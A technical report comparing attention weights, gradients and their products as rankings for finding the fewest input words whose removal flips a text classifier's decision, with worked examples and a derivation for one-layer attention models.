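# Attention weights, gradients and their products: which ranking finds the fewest inputs whose removal changes a model's decision

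## The scores, and what it means to remove the fewest inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. In a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "positive review" and "negative review", the parts are usually words, and ordering the words by their numbers produces a ranking. Anyone with access to the classifier can test the ranking by removing words from the top down until the decision changes and counting how many were removed. If removing the top two words is enough, the decision depended on them, whereas a ranking that requires removing two hundred doesn't explain much.

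Many classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and averages the words using those weights. Researchers have often presented the weights as a ranking of the words by importance. Words can also be ranked by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when some quantity inside the model changes slightly, or by the gradient multiplied by that quantity. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared rankings by attention, by gradient and by their product at the attention layer, counting how many items had to be removed before the decision changed.

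### A classifier with one attention layer

The early experiments used small models whose parts are easy to write down. The notation here roughly follows *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). A lookup table turns word $i$ into a list of numbers, its input vector $x_i$. An encoder then turns the input vectors into hidden representations $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each of the $T$ words. Jain and Wallace mostly used a recurrent encoder that processes the text in both directions, so $h_i$ is contextualized, meaning that it carries information about the surrounding words as well as word $i$.

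The attention layer computes a relevance score $e_i$ for each $h_i$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The layer uses them to average the hidden representations into one vector, $h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. A final layer computes a score for each class, $z_c = w_c \cdot h_\alpha$, where $w_c$ is a vector of learned numbers for class $c$. The model picks the class with the highest score, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

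An "item" below is whatever unit a ranking orders, which may be a word, a sentence, an image patch, or the hidden representation of one of these. A word differs from its hidden representation because the representation may also include information from other words. In "not good", for example, the hidden representation of "good" may already reflect the "not". Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, made this one of their main arguments against reading attention as word importance, since attention weights apply to the representations.

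Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, apply attention in many layers, each with several "heads" working in parallel. Producing a single attention ranking therefore requires a rule for combining the heads. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the two usual rules, the average and the maximum over heads, and note that they can give very different explanations. A model with one layer and one head needs no such rule.

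### The three scores at the attention layer

Let $y$ be the output that needs explaining, usually the score or the probability of the predicted class.

The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is item $i$'s share of the average. It is never negative, and it does not show which class $h_i$ makes more likely. Lopardo and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where the final layer maps an item's content to zero, the item has no direct effect on the output, however large its weight.

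The attention gradient, $\nabla\alpha_i = \partial y / \partial \alpha_i$, is the rate at which the output rises as the item's weight rises, with the other weights held still. If $y$ is the class score, it takes one line to work out. Substituting the average into the final layer gives

$$z_c = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(w_c \cdot h_i)$$

and the derivative with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $w_c \cdot h_i$. This is how strongly the item's content favours the class per unit of attention. The number is the same whether the item gets most of the attention or almost none, so an item with a negligible weight can come top of the attention-gradient ranking.

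Attention × gradient, $\alpha_i \nabla\alpha_i$, multiplies the two. When $y$ is the class score, the product equals $\alpha_i (w_c \cdot h_i)$, the term that item $i$ adds to the sum above. Its sign gives the item's polarity, positive if the item supports the predicted class and negative if it counts against it. Serrano and Smith used the top class's probability for $y$ instead of its score, because their tasks had five or ten classes and the decision can change when another class's score rises as well as when the top class's score falls.

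The product is still in use. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a paper on explaining the image-and-text model CLIP, writes it for a whole table of attention weights as $\nabla A \odot A$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. It also describes a variant for transformers that keeps only the positive gradients. That variant gives an item with negative polarity a score of zero, the same as an item that did nothing.

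### The two scores at the word vectors

The other gradient, the input gradient $\nabla_{x_i} y$, is computed back through the attention layer and the encoder to the word's vector. It gives the rate of change of the output with respect to each number in that vector, so it is a vector itself. A ranking needs one number per word, and the several ways of reducing the gradient to a single number give different rankings.

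Suppose a word has the input vector $x = (1, 2)$ and the gradient $g = (3, -4)$. The length of the gradient is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, the sum of its absolute values is 7, and the mean of its entries is −0.5. Its dot product with the input vector is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times (-4) = -5$. If another word has the same gradient but the input vector $(2, 1)$, the gradient's length is still 5, but the dot product is $6 - 4 = 2$.

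The length measures sensitivity: how fast the output would move if someone nudged the word's vector in the most effective direction. It has no sign. The dot product, known as input × gradient, estimates something else, namely how much the output would fall if the vector shrank to zero:

$$y(x_i) - y(0) \approx x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} y$$

A value of −5 means that, by this straight-line estimate, removing the first word would raise the class score by 5, so the word counts against the decision. Lopardo and colleagues give an example from a sentiment classifier, where several scores rank the word "questionable" as very important. Attention, the gradient's mean and its two lengths do not mark the word as negative. Input × gradient does, and so does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words missing.

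For text, the dot product goes back to Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), who were looking for the sentences of a film review that best showed its verdict in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. Their derivation starts with each word entering the model as a row of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's vector with the gradient with respect to that vector. They then ranked by the absolute value of this product, which discards its sign. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, called the product gradient\*input and interpreted it as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

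Input × gradient only estimates how the output changes when an input is set to zero, and the estimate can fail completely. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example of a small network with two inputs, both at −1, whose output is 0.1. Setting both inputs to zero raises the output to 0.5, but one unit in the network is switched off at the starting point, so both gradients and both products are zero. The scores also may not add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, that they do so only for linear models. For $y = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), each input scores 1, for a total of 2, while the output is 1.

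### Keeping the two products apart

The name "gradient times input" is ambiguous, because every layer of a network has inputs. Attention × gradient multiplies each attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, by its gradient, while input × gradient multiplies the word vectors by their gradients. Software packages also offer Layer Gradient × Activation, which multiplies at a hidden layer. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested this method and Input × Gradient separately in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* and got clearly different results.

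The word "saliency" is also ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey use it for the raw gradient, with or without its sign. Bastings and Filippova call that quantity sensitivity and reserve saliency for scores such as input × gradient. The "gradient" score in Jain and Wallace's experiments is input × gradient without the sign, because it is the absolute value of the same dictionary-entry derivative that Denil and colleagues used. We need to know which formula a paper used to interpret its finding that gradients beat attention or disagree with it.

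The products are related, though, and a formula from Lopardo and colleagues makes it possible to see how. Their model has one attention layer and no encoder in front of it. Each word vector produces a value $v_i = W_v x_i$, which enters the average, and a key $W_k x_i$, which the layer compares with a fixed query $q$ to set the attention. With a single head and a single output score, the input gradient is

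$$\nabla_{x_i} y = \alpha_i \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{w \cdot (v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

where $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of the values and $d$ is the size of the keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the word contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the word attracts. Jain and Wallace blocked that second route in their own experiments by computing gradients with the attention weights held fixed. Do the same here and take the dot product with $x_i$, and what remains is $\alpha_i (w \cdot v_i)$, which is attention × gradient. So in this very simple model, with attention frozen, the two products are the same number. Let the attention vary, or put an encoder in front, and they generally come apart.

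### Running the procedure

A removal set is a set of items whose removal changes the predicted class. The smallest removal set is the standard for judging a ranking. The flip fraction is the share of items removed, starting from the top of a ranking, when the class first changes, so a lower fraction means a better ranking.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a two-class model without an encoder classifies the six-word review "slow film but funny and touching". Two classes need only one score, and the review counts as positive if that score is above zero. Using the probability of "positive" instead would multiply all the gradients by the same positive number, which would not change the order.

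| Item | $\alpha$ | $\nabla\alpha$ | $\alpha\nabla\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.25 | −1.6 | −0.40 |
| film | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| but | 0.10 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| funny | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| and | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| touching | 0.04 | 3.0 | 0.12 |

The last column adds up to 0.14, so the decision is "positive". Removing an item means setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others so that they sum to 1 again.

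The attention ranking puts "film" first. Without it, the remaining products sum to 0.07, and dividing by the remaining attention of 0.65 gives a score of 0.11, which is still positive. Removing "slow" next raises the score to 1.18, because "slow" counted against the decision. Removing "funny" then lowers the score to −0.15, which changes the decision. This took three of the six items, so the flip fraction is 0.50.

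The attention-gradient ranking starts with "touching", which has the most favourable content but hardly any attention. Removing it lowers the score to 0.02, and removing "funny" as well lowers it to −0.63, for a flip fraction of 0.33. The attention × gradient ranking starts with "funny". Removing that one word lowers the score to −0.45, which is enough to flip the decision, so the flip fraction is 0.17 and {funny} is the smallest removal set.

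These numbers favour the product because they were chosen to separate the rankings, so they are not evidence about real classifiers. They do illustrate two ways to waste a removal. Ranking by attention removed one word with almost no effect and another with the wrong polarity, while ranking by gradient removed a word that had little weight in the average.

They also show why the procedure stops at the first change. Removing "funny" changes the decision to "negative", but removing "slow" as well brings the score back above zero, to 0.07, so a set that contains a removal set may not be one itself.

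The flip fraction can be high for real texts. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports a mean flip fraction of 0.77 for attention × gradient on the ADR dataset with ordinary attention mechanisms, which means that, on average, more than three quarters of the text had to be removed to change the model's decision. One of the paper's modified attention mechanisms lowered the mean to 0.34.

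Sometimes the class never changes as items are removed. In those cases, Serrano and Smith also removed the last item and fed the final layer a vector of zeros. If the model still gave the original class, they left the text out of the analysis.

The number of items that any ranking removes to change the decision is an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that would change it. Finding that smallest set by brute force means trying 63 combinations for a text of six words, and more than 10^30 for a text of 104 words, the average length in one of Serrano and Smith's datasets. Serrano and Smith instead compared rankings with one another. If a second ranking changes the decision by removing fewer items, the first did not find the smallest set.

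### Erasure and deletion

The example erased items at the attention layer, so the encoder runs once, its output stays fixed, and only the attention weights change. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights because otherwise the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the final layer's training, and the output might then reveal little about the model's normal behaviour.

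Erasure tests how important the inputs to the attention layer are, which can differ from how important the words are. If the representation of "not" is erased from "not good", the representation of "good" may still contain the negation. Serrano and Smith acknowledged this and described their test as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

Deletion at the input removes the word itself and runs the whole model again. We can leave the word out, replace its vector with zeros, or put a placeholder in its position, and the choice can affect the word's score. Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for LIME, which in their setting replaces words with an "unknown word" placeholder. In this formula, a word's score depends on the difference between what the word contributes and what the placeholder contributes in the same position. A word that acts like the placeholder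 scores near zero, even if it adds a good deal to the output.

Another problem, raised by Bastings and Filippova, is that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change mainly because the text is unusual, not because of the missing word. Erasure at the attention layer can have the same problem, although the rescaling is meant to reduce it.

Erasure and deletion are equivalent in one case, when the model has no encoder and ignores word positions. Leaving a word out of the softmax then redistributes its weight among the other words in proportion to their own weights, just as zeroing its weight and rescaling the rest would. The two tests differ more as each word's representation depends more on the words around it, so a ranking can do well on one and badly on the other.

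### Removal sets and retained sets

A retained set is a set of items that preserves the predicted class when all other items are removed. It can differ from a removal set in both size and the items it contains.

For example, the review "brilliant and moving" might have attention weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and attention gradients 2, −0.5 and 2. The score is 1.5, so the decision is "positive". Keeping only "brilliant" or only "moving" gives a score of 2, so the smallest retained set has one word. Erasing just one of those two words leaves a score of 1.17. The score turns negative only when both are erased, so the smallest removal set has two words.

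This kind of redundancy is common in ordinary text. Serrano and Smith mention a question about sport in which any one of several sentences would be enough to identify the right class, so a removal set has to include them all.

The removal set can also be smaller than the retained set. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences in which the positive class required two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, to appear together. If a model has learned this rule perfectly, losing either pattern changes its decision, so a removal set needs only one of them, while a retained set needs both.

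Researchers test both properties, often under other names. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the common terms, comprehensiveness for the damage done by removing the top items and sufficiency for how well the top items do alone. In 2014, Denil and colleagues tested sufficiency by cutting film reviews down to at most a fifth of their sentences and giving the remainder to a separate, simpler classifier. It was right 82.84% of the time, against 83.04% on the full reviews. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how many sentences someone would have to remove to change a verdict. A review that makes the same point ten times would do very well on this test but have a very large removal set.

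### What a small removal set is worth

The argument for using small removal sets as explanations is that they are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the model's output depended on. If removing "funny" changes the decision, then the decision depended on "funny" in that text, under that way of removing words. Anyone can check this by repeating the removal, without having to trust the ranking used to choose the word.

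The size of the set matters because a person has to be able to understand the explanation. Serrano and Smith argue that a decision resting on hundreds of words is hard to call transparent, even if no smaller set exists. Even a low flip fraction can mean a lot of words when the document is long. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* gives an average of 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one of its better mechanisms on a dataset of hospital records, which is much better than hundreds but still a long list to read as a reason.

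People may find a small removal set implausible, meaning that it doesn't fit their intuition. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know what a model is doing should care less about plausibility than about faithfulness. If removing the word "film" changes a sentiment classifier's decision, the explanation looks absurd, but the developer has probably found a fault in the classifier.

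The smallest set also doesn't have to be unique. In the DNA example, each of the two patterns is a smallest removal set by itself, so a ranking that puts GATA first is exactly as efficient as one that puts CAGATG first. Two rankings can therefore have the same flip fraction on the same text even when the items removed are entirely different.

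## Mathematical analysis: when each ranking is exactly right

In a classifier with one attention layer and a linear final layer, a short calculation finds the smallest removal set exactly and shows when a ranking by attention or by gradient will find it too. The derivation is new to this report, though it adds only one step to an older result about linear classifiers. It applies to erasure at the attention layer, which leaves the encoder's output fixed, so the result holds however much the encoder has mixed the words together.

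### The smallest removal set

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $r$ any other class, a rival. The final layer usually adds a constant to each class score, its bias, so that $z_c = w_c \cdot h_\alpha + b_c$. The model prefers $c$ to $r$ as long as the margin $M = z_c - z_r$ is positive. Because the attention weights sum to 1, we can divide the difference between the two biases among the items in proportion to their attention, which gives

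$$M = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i, \qquad m_i = (w_c - w_r)\cdot h_i + (b_c - b_r)$$

The number $m_i$ is the margin the model would have if item $i$ received all the attention. Item $i$ supports the decision against this rival if $m_i$ is positive and opposes it if $m_i$ is negative.

Now erase a set of items $E$ and rescale the remaining weights. The new margin is

$$M_E = \frac{M - \sum_{i \in E} \alpha_i m_i}{1 - \sum_{i \in E} \alpha_i}$$

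The denominator is the attention left over. It is positive as long as any item remains, so it cannot affect the sign. The model stops preferring $c$ to $r$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i \in E} \alpha_i m_i > M$$

Each item therefore contributes a fixed amount, $\alpha_i m_i$, towards a fixed total, whichever other items have been removed. Taking the largest amounts first passes the total with the fewest items, because no set of $k$ items has a larger sum than the $k$ largest. With two classes, removing items in decreasing order of $\alpha_i m_i$ therefore always finds a smallest removal set.

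With more than two classes, the decision changes as soon as any rival overtakes $c$. To find the fewest removals, we sort the items once for each rival, count the removals that rival needs to overtake $c$, and take the smallest count. The rival with the smallest margin does not always need the fewest removals. For example, a margin of 0.2 takes seven removals if each product is 0.03, while a margin of 0.5 takes only one if a single product is 0.6.

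This applies to the experiments of Serrano and Smith, whose models end in a linear layer with a softmax and who erased items only at the last attention layer. They compared rankings with one another because searching all subsets would have taken too long, but in models of this form that search is unnecessary. For their two ten-class datasets, nine sorts per text would have found the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision. The models in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* have the same final step.

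Some texts have no removal set if at least one item must remain, because when every $m_i$ is positive against every rival, no weighted average of them can be negative. In such cases Serrano and Smith used a vector of zeros, which leaves only the biases. Whether the text then counted as a flip depended on which class had the largest bias, not on the importance of the last item.

The older result concerns classifiers that add up a coefficient for each feature present. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, give the example of a model that predicts intelligence from the Facebook pages a person likes. Removing pages in order of coefficient times value, largest first, gives a smallest set that changes the prediction. They credit the proof to Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*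 (2014). *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) similarly proves that, in linear text models, removing the words with the largest coefficient times value lowers the prediction at least as much as removing any other set of the same size. In an attention layer, erasing one item raises the weights of all the others, so the proof must also show that this rescaling multiplies all the remaining weights by the same positive number.

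That step fails if the layer has several heads. Erasing an item removes a different share of attention from each head, so each head rescales by a different factor and there is no common denominator to ignore. The step also fails when words are deleted from the input, because removing one word can change the hidden representations of the rest. An item's contribution then depends on which other items remain, and finding the smallest set becomes computationally hard in general.

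### What the usual score leaves out

The attention × gradient score in Serrano and Smith's experiments is close to $\alpha_i m_i$ but not identical. They took the gradient of the predicted class's probability, $p_c$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_c \sum_{r \neq c} p_r \,(w_c - w_r)\cdot h_i$$

This score averages over the rival classes, weighting each by its probability, and omits the biases. With two classes and no bias, it equals $m_i$ times a positive constant, so the ranking is optimal. Otherwise, the ranking can remove more inputs than are needed to change the decision.

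Suppose two rivals are equally likely and the biases are zero. The invented products $\alpha_i m_i$ are:

| Item | Against rival 1 | Against rival 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

The usual score ranks inputs by the last column, so B is removed first. Removing B takes 0.3 off a total of 0.4 for each rival, so the decision doesn't change until A is removed too. Ranking for rival 1 alone puts A first, and removing A is enough to change the decision. Averaging does less harm when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, because the average is then almost the same as that rival's own column.

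The missing bias matters because of the rescaling. Suppose two classes have a bias difference of 1 in favour of the decision, and three items have attention 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with $(w_c - w_r)\cdot h_i$ equal to 0.2, 1.5 and −2.8. The usual products are 0.10, 0.30 and −0.84, so the second item ranks first. With the bias included, the products are 0.60, 0.50 and −0.54, the margin is 0.56, and the first item ranks first. Removing the first item changes the decision, but removing the second does not. An item with a lot of attention carries a large share of the bias, which the usual score leaves out.

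If an experimenter erased items without rescaling, the bias would not change, so with two classes the usual product, which omits the bias, would give exactly the right ranking. Serrano and Smith avoided erasing items this way.

### Three cases

The following cases have two classes and no bias, so $m_i$ is the attention gradient of the margin. In case (a), the rankings by attention and by content are almost entirely different.

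| Item | $\alpha_i$ | $m_i$ | $\alpha_i m_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

The margin is 0.67. The product ranking changes the decision after two removals, items 1 and 3, which total 0.70. The gradient ranking takes four removals, because items 5, 3 and 4 total only 0.57 and it needs item 1 as well. The attention ranking never changes the decision while any item remains. It removes item 1 and then item 2, which opposes the decision, so the second removal undoes most of the progress. After four removals the total is 0.52, and the one item left still supports the decision.

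In case (b) the attention weights are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, with $m$ equal to 1, −1, −0.5, 2 and 3. The margin is 0.39, and the first item's product is 0.50, so removing that item alone changes the decision. The product and attention rankings both put it first and need one removal. The gradient ranking puts the last two items ahead of it and needs three.

In case (c), every item has equal attention. Dividing every $m_i$ by the same number does not change their order, so the gradient and product rankings are the same. With the $m$ values of case (b) and a weight of 0.20 each, both rankings change the decision after two removals. The attention ranking is a five-way tie, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. Removing items from last to first changes the decision after two removals, but removing them from first to last never changes it.

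| Ranking | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention gradient | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention | never | 1 | depends on ties |

The Facebook example also falls under case (c). Each page a person likes has the value 1, so the coefficient alone ranks that person's liked pages just as well as the product does.

### When one factor is enough

Among items that support the decision, the logarithm of the product is $\log \alpha_i + \log m_i$, so the factor that varies more has more influence on the order. Attention puts two supporting items in the right order if the ratio of their weights is larger than the opposing ratio of their contents. In case (b), item 1 has 12.5 times the attention of item 5, and item 5 has only three times the content of item 1, so attention orders them correctly.

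The softmax often produces large ratios between attention weights. A difference of 3 between two relevance scores becomes a factor of about 20 between the weights, so the item with the lower score needs about 20 times the content to contribute as much. These large ratios favour ranking by attention over ranking by gradient when the heavily weighted items all support the decision.

However, attention weights do not distinguish opposing items from supporting ones. Ranking by attention therefore removes opposing items with large weights early, which makes the decision more secure. Ranking by $m_i$ removes all opposing items last. If at least one item opposes the decision, this ranking must change the decision by the time it has removed every supporting item, because the remaining items have a negative average. Ranking by attention has no such guarantee, as case (a) shows.

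The guarantee is most useful when the decision changes only after many removals. If a text has 100 supporting items and the smallest removal set contains 80 of them, the gradient ranking removes at most 20 more than necessary. This might be why Serrano and Smith found the gradient ranking close to the product ranking in models with encoders, where even the better rankings often required removing a large share of the text. Confirming this would require the individual products, since flat attention could produce the same pattern.

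Heavily concentrated attention doesn't guarantee a small removal set. If one item has 90% of the attention and $m = 1$, and the rest have $m = 0.5$, erasing the first item shifts its weight to the others, which also support the decision. So no removal set exists, even though the ranking is correct.

Training does not necessarily concentrate attention on the items that support a particular decision. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studies a one-layer attention model with a linear head, much like the one here, and finds that training directs attention to tokens that correlate with the labels. Some of these tokens may count against the decision. "Superb" and "awful" are both informative about film reviews, so attention could favour both in a mixed review, but erasing "awful" from a review classed as positive does not help change the decision.

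*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) examines a case where only some tokens carry a signal. Its model scores each token by comparing it with a vector $q$, averages the tokens using the softmax of those scores, and classifies the average with a second vector $w$ and a bias. Signal tokens get more attention when $q$ points in a similar direction to the signal. If $q$ and $w$ point in exactly the same direction and the text is classified as positive, the tokens with the most attention also support that class most strongly, so all three rankings find a smallest removal set.

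When the same model classes a text as negative, the attention ranking is backwards. The items with the most attention are the ones that most favour "positive", so erasing them makes the remaining average even more negative, and erasing items in this order never changes the decision. A model's attention can therefore rank inputs perfectly for one class and be useless for the other.

### Input × gradient as an estimate of removal

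Input × gradient belongs to a different test, in which a word's vector shrinks to zero and the whole model runs again. A Taylor expansion around the actual input gives

$$y(0) = y(x_i) - x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} y + \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_i^\top H x_i - \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Input × gradient keeps the first-order term and ignores the rest.

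In a linear model $y = \sum_i w \cdot x_i + b$, setting one word's vector to zero lowers the output by exactly $w \cdot x_i$, which is the word's input × gradient score. Setting a group of words to zero lowers it by the sum of their scores. With two classes, the earlier argument therefore applies, and removing the words with the largest scores first gives a smallest removal set. Removing a word does not rescale the others, and the bias does not affect the ranking. If the bias is zero, the scores also add up to the output.

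The same estimate works for replacements other than zero. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write it as the difference between a component's current value and its replacement value, multiplied by the gradient at the current value. They use it to study components inside language models and warn that gradients can be an unreliable guide to the actual effect of the replacement.

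### Saturation

The estimate is badly wrong when an output saturates, or levels off. Take $y = 1 - e^{-x}$, where $x$ measures how much evidence a word provides. The output rises quickly at first and then flattens just below 1. Removing the word lowers the output by $1 - e^{-x}$, but input × gradient estimates the drop as $x e^{-x}$.

| $x$ | Actual drop | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
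| 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.149 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

The estimate is good for weak evidence. Beyond $x = 1$, the estimate falls as the evidence gets stronger, because the gradient shrinks faster than $x$ grows.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a model adds two such terms, with $x = 1$ for one word and $x = 5$ for the other, and outputs "positive" if the total exceeds 0.8. The total is 1.63. Removing the word with $x = 5$ leaves 0.63 and changes the decision. Input × gradient and the plain gradient both rank the word with $x = 1$ first, but removing it leaves 0.99, so both rankings need two removals when one is enough.

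Integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues use as a baseline, averages the gradient over points on a straight line from the replacement to the actual input. For a single variable, the exact average multiplied by the distance equals the actual drop. In practice, the software uses a finite number of points, each requiring another gradient computation. With $x = 5$, Arora and colleagues' formula gives 0.58 with five points and 0.94 with fifty, while the true value is 0.99.

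Averaging over many inputs also helps with flat regions, because a word with no gradient in one text may have one in another. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for time series. It takes the gradient of the log-probability of a variable's next value with respect to a past input, squares it, and averages it over the data. The average is above zero exactly when that input is a direct cause. The assumptions include a time window that covers all the causes, no effects within a single time step, and no hidden variables that create misleading dependence. The theorem identifies which inputs matter across a whole dataset, so it doesn't help in choosing which words to remove from a particular text.

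### The input gradient in a one-layer attention model

The one-head formula for the input gradient given earlier is a special case of a theorem by Lopardo and colleagues. With several heads, the gradient is the average of that formula over the heads. In each head, the attention weight multiplies both the term for what the word contributes and the term for how much attention the word attracts.

The gradient contains $\alpha_i$ as a factor, so a saliency ranking partly reflects the attention ranking, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this shared factor may explain some of the correlation between gradients and attention weights, but they caution that the explanation may not hold in deeper models. The gradient also includes the final layer, which attention omits. If a word's value vector is close to the average value, the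 part of the gradient that reflects the word's effect on attention nearly vanishes, and the remaining part can count against the decision even though $\alpha_i$ is positive.

To get input × gradient, take the dot product with the word's vector. With one head and no biases, write $s_i = w \cdot v_i$ for the word's content and $e_i$ for its relevance score, the number that goes into the softmax. The theorem then gives

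$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} y = \alpha_i \left[\, s_i + e_i\,(s_i - y) \,\right]$$

The first part, $\alpha_i s_i$, is attention × gradient, which is optimal for erasure in this model. The second part appears because shrinking a word's vector also shrinks its relevance score towards zero. A word with a score of zero still gets a share of the attention, since $\exp(0) = 1$, so shrinking its vector to zero turns the word into a blank rather than removing it.

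It also follows, by our own derivation, that two models can have identical attention weights and outputs for every text but different input × gradient scores. Adding the same constant to every relevance score leaves the softmax unchanged, and two models can differ by such a constant if all the word vectors have one coordinate with the same fixed value. The table compares two such sets of relevance scores for case (a), where the output is 0.67.

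| Item | $\alpha_i s_i$ | $e_i$, model A | Score, model A | $e_i$, model B | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.67 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 1.79 | −1.20 | −1.29 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.52 | −1.98 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.16 | −2.39 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −3.08 | −0.21 |

In model A, input × gradient ranks items 1 and 3 first and changes the decision in two removals, the fewest possible. In model B, it ranks the opposing item first and the item with the strongest content last. Removing items in that order never changes the decision while any item is left. A user could not tell which model they had from its behaviour on actual texts.

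LIME, the method based on copies of the text with words missing, comes out closer to the optimal product. In Lopardo and colleagues' approximate formula, its score for a word that appears once is

$$\frac{3}{2K} \sum_{\text{heads}} \left( \alpha_i s_i - \alpha_i' s_i' \right)$$

where $K$ is the number of heads and $\alpha_i' s_i'$ is the corresponding product for a text made entirely of "unknown word" placeholders. With one head, this is attention × gradient minus a baseline, times a constant. If the baseline is about the same at every position, the two rankings agree. The theorem assumes long texts without repeated words, although the authors' experiments with ordinary reviews, including one with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words, matched the formula well. Their model has a single layer with no skip connections and no nonlinearity apart from the softmax, and they expect approximation errors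 to build up in deeper networks.

### Attention and normalization in transformers

The input × gradient scores in the table sum to 0.30 for both models, against an output of 0.67. In general they sum to

$$\sum_i x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} y = y + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i (s_i - y)$$

and the last term is the covariance between relevance and content, using the attention weights as probabilities. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found the same kind of term in the attention heads of transformers. They were studying conservation, the requirement that the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output.

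Their method treats input × gradient as a quantity that each layer passes back to the layer below. Write $R(x_i)$ for the score of a layer's input $x_i$ and $R(y_j)$ for the score of its output $y_j$. By the chain rule, $R(x_i)$ is the sum over all outputs of $R(y_j)$ multiplied by the ratio $x_i / y_j$ and by the rate at which $y_j$ changes with $x_i$.

Comparing the total score before and after each layer then shows which layers change it. An attention head changes the total by twice a covariance between the relevance scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the gradient of the output. The factor of two arises because the query also comes from tokens, whereas it was fixed in the one-layer calculation. The covariance is likely to be nonzero because the relevance scores are functions of the same token vectors.

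Layer normalization does more damage. This operation, which transformers apply repeatedly, subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left( 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains, because doubling all the activations also doubles their standard deviation, so the result hardly changes. The gradient in that direction is almost zero, as it was on the flat part of $1 - e^{-x}$. Normalization therefore produces saturation even when no single word provides overwhelming evidence. The individual scores can be large, but the positive and negative ones must nearly cancel, which makes their signs a poor guide to polarity.

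Ali and colleagues checked this on two trained transformers, one for film-review sentiment and one for images of digits. The input × gradient totals followed the outputs poorly in both, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated. To remedy this, they treat the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants when computing the gradient. Later methods for larger models also use this idea. Holding the attention weights constant removes the covariance term, and in the one-layer model input × gradient becomes attention × gradient again.

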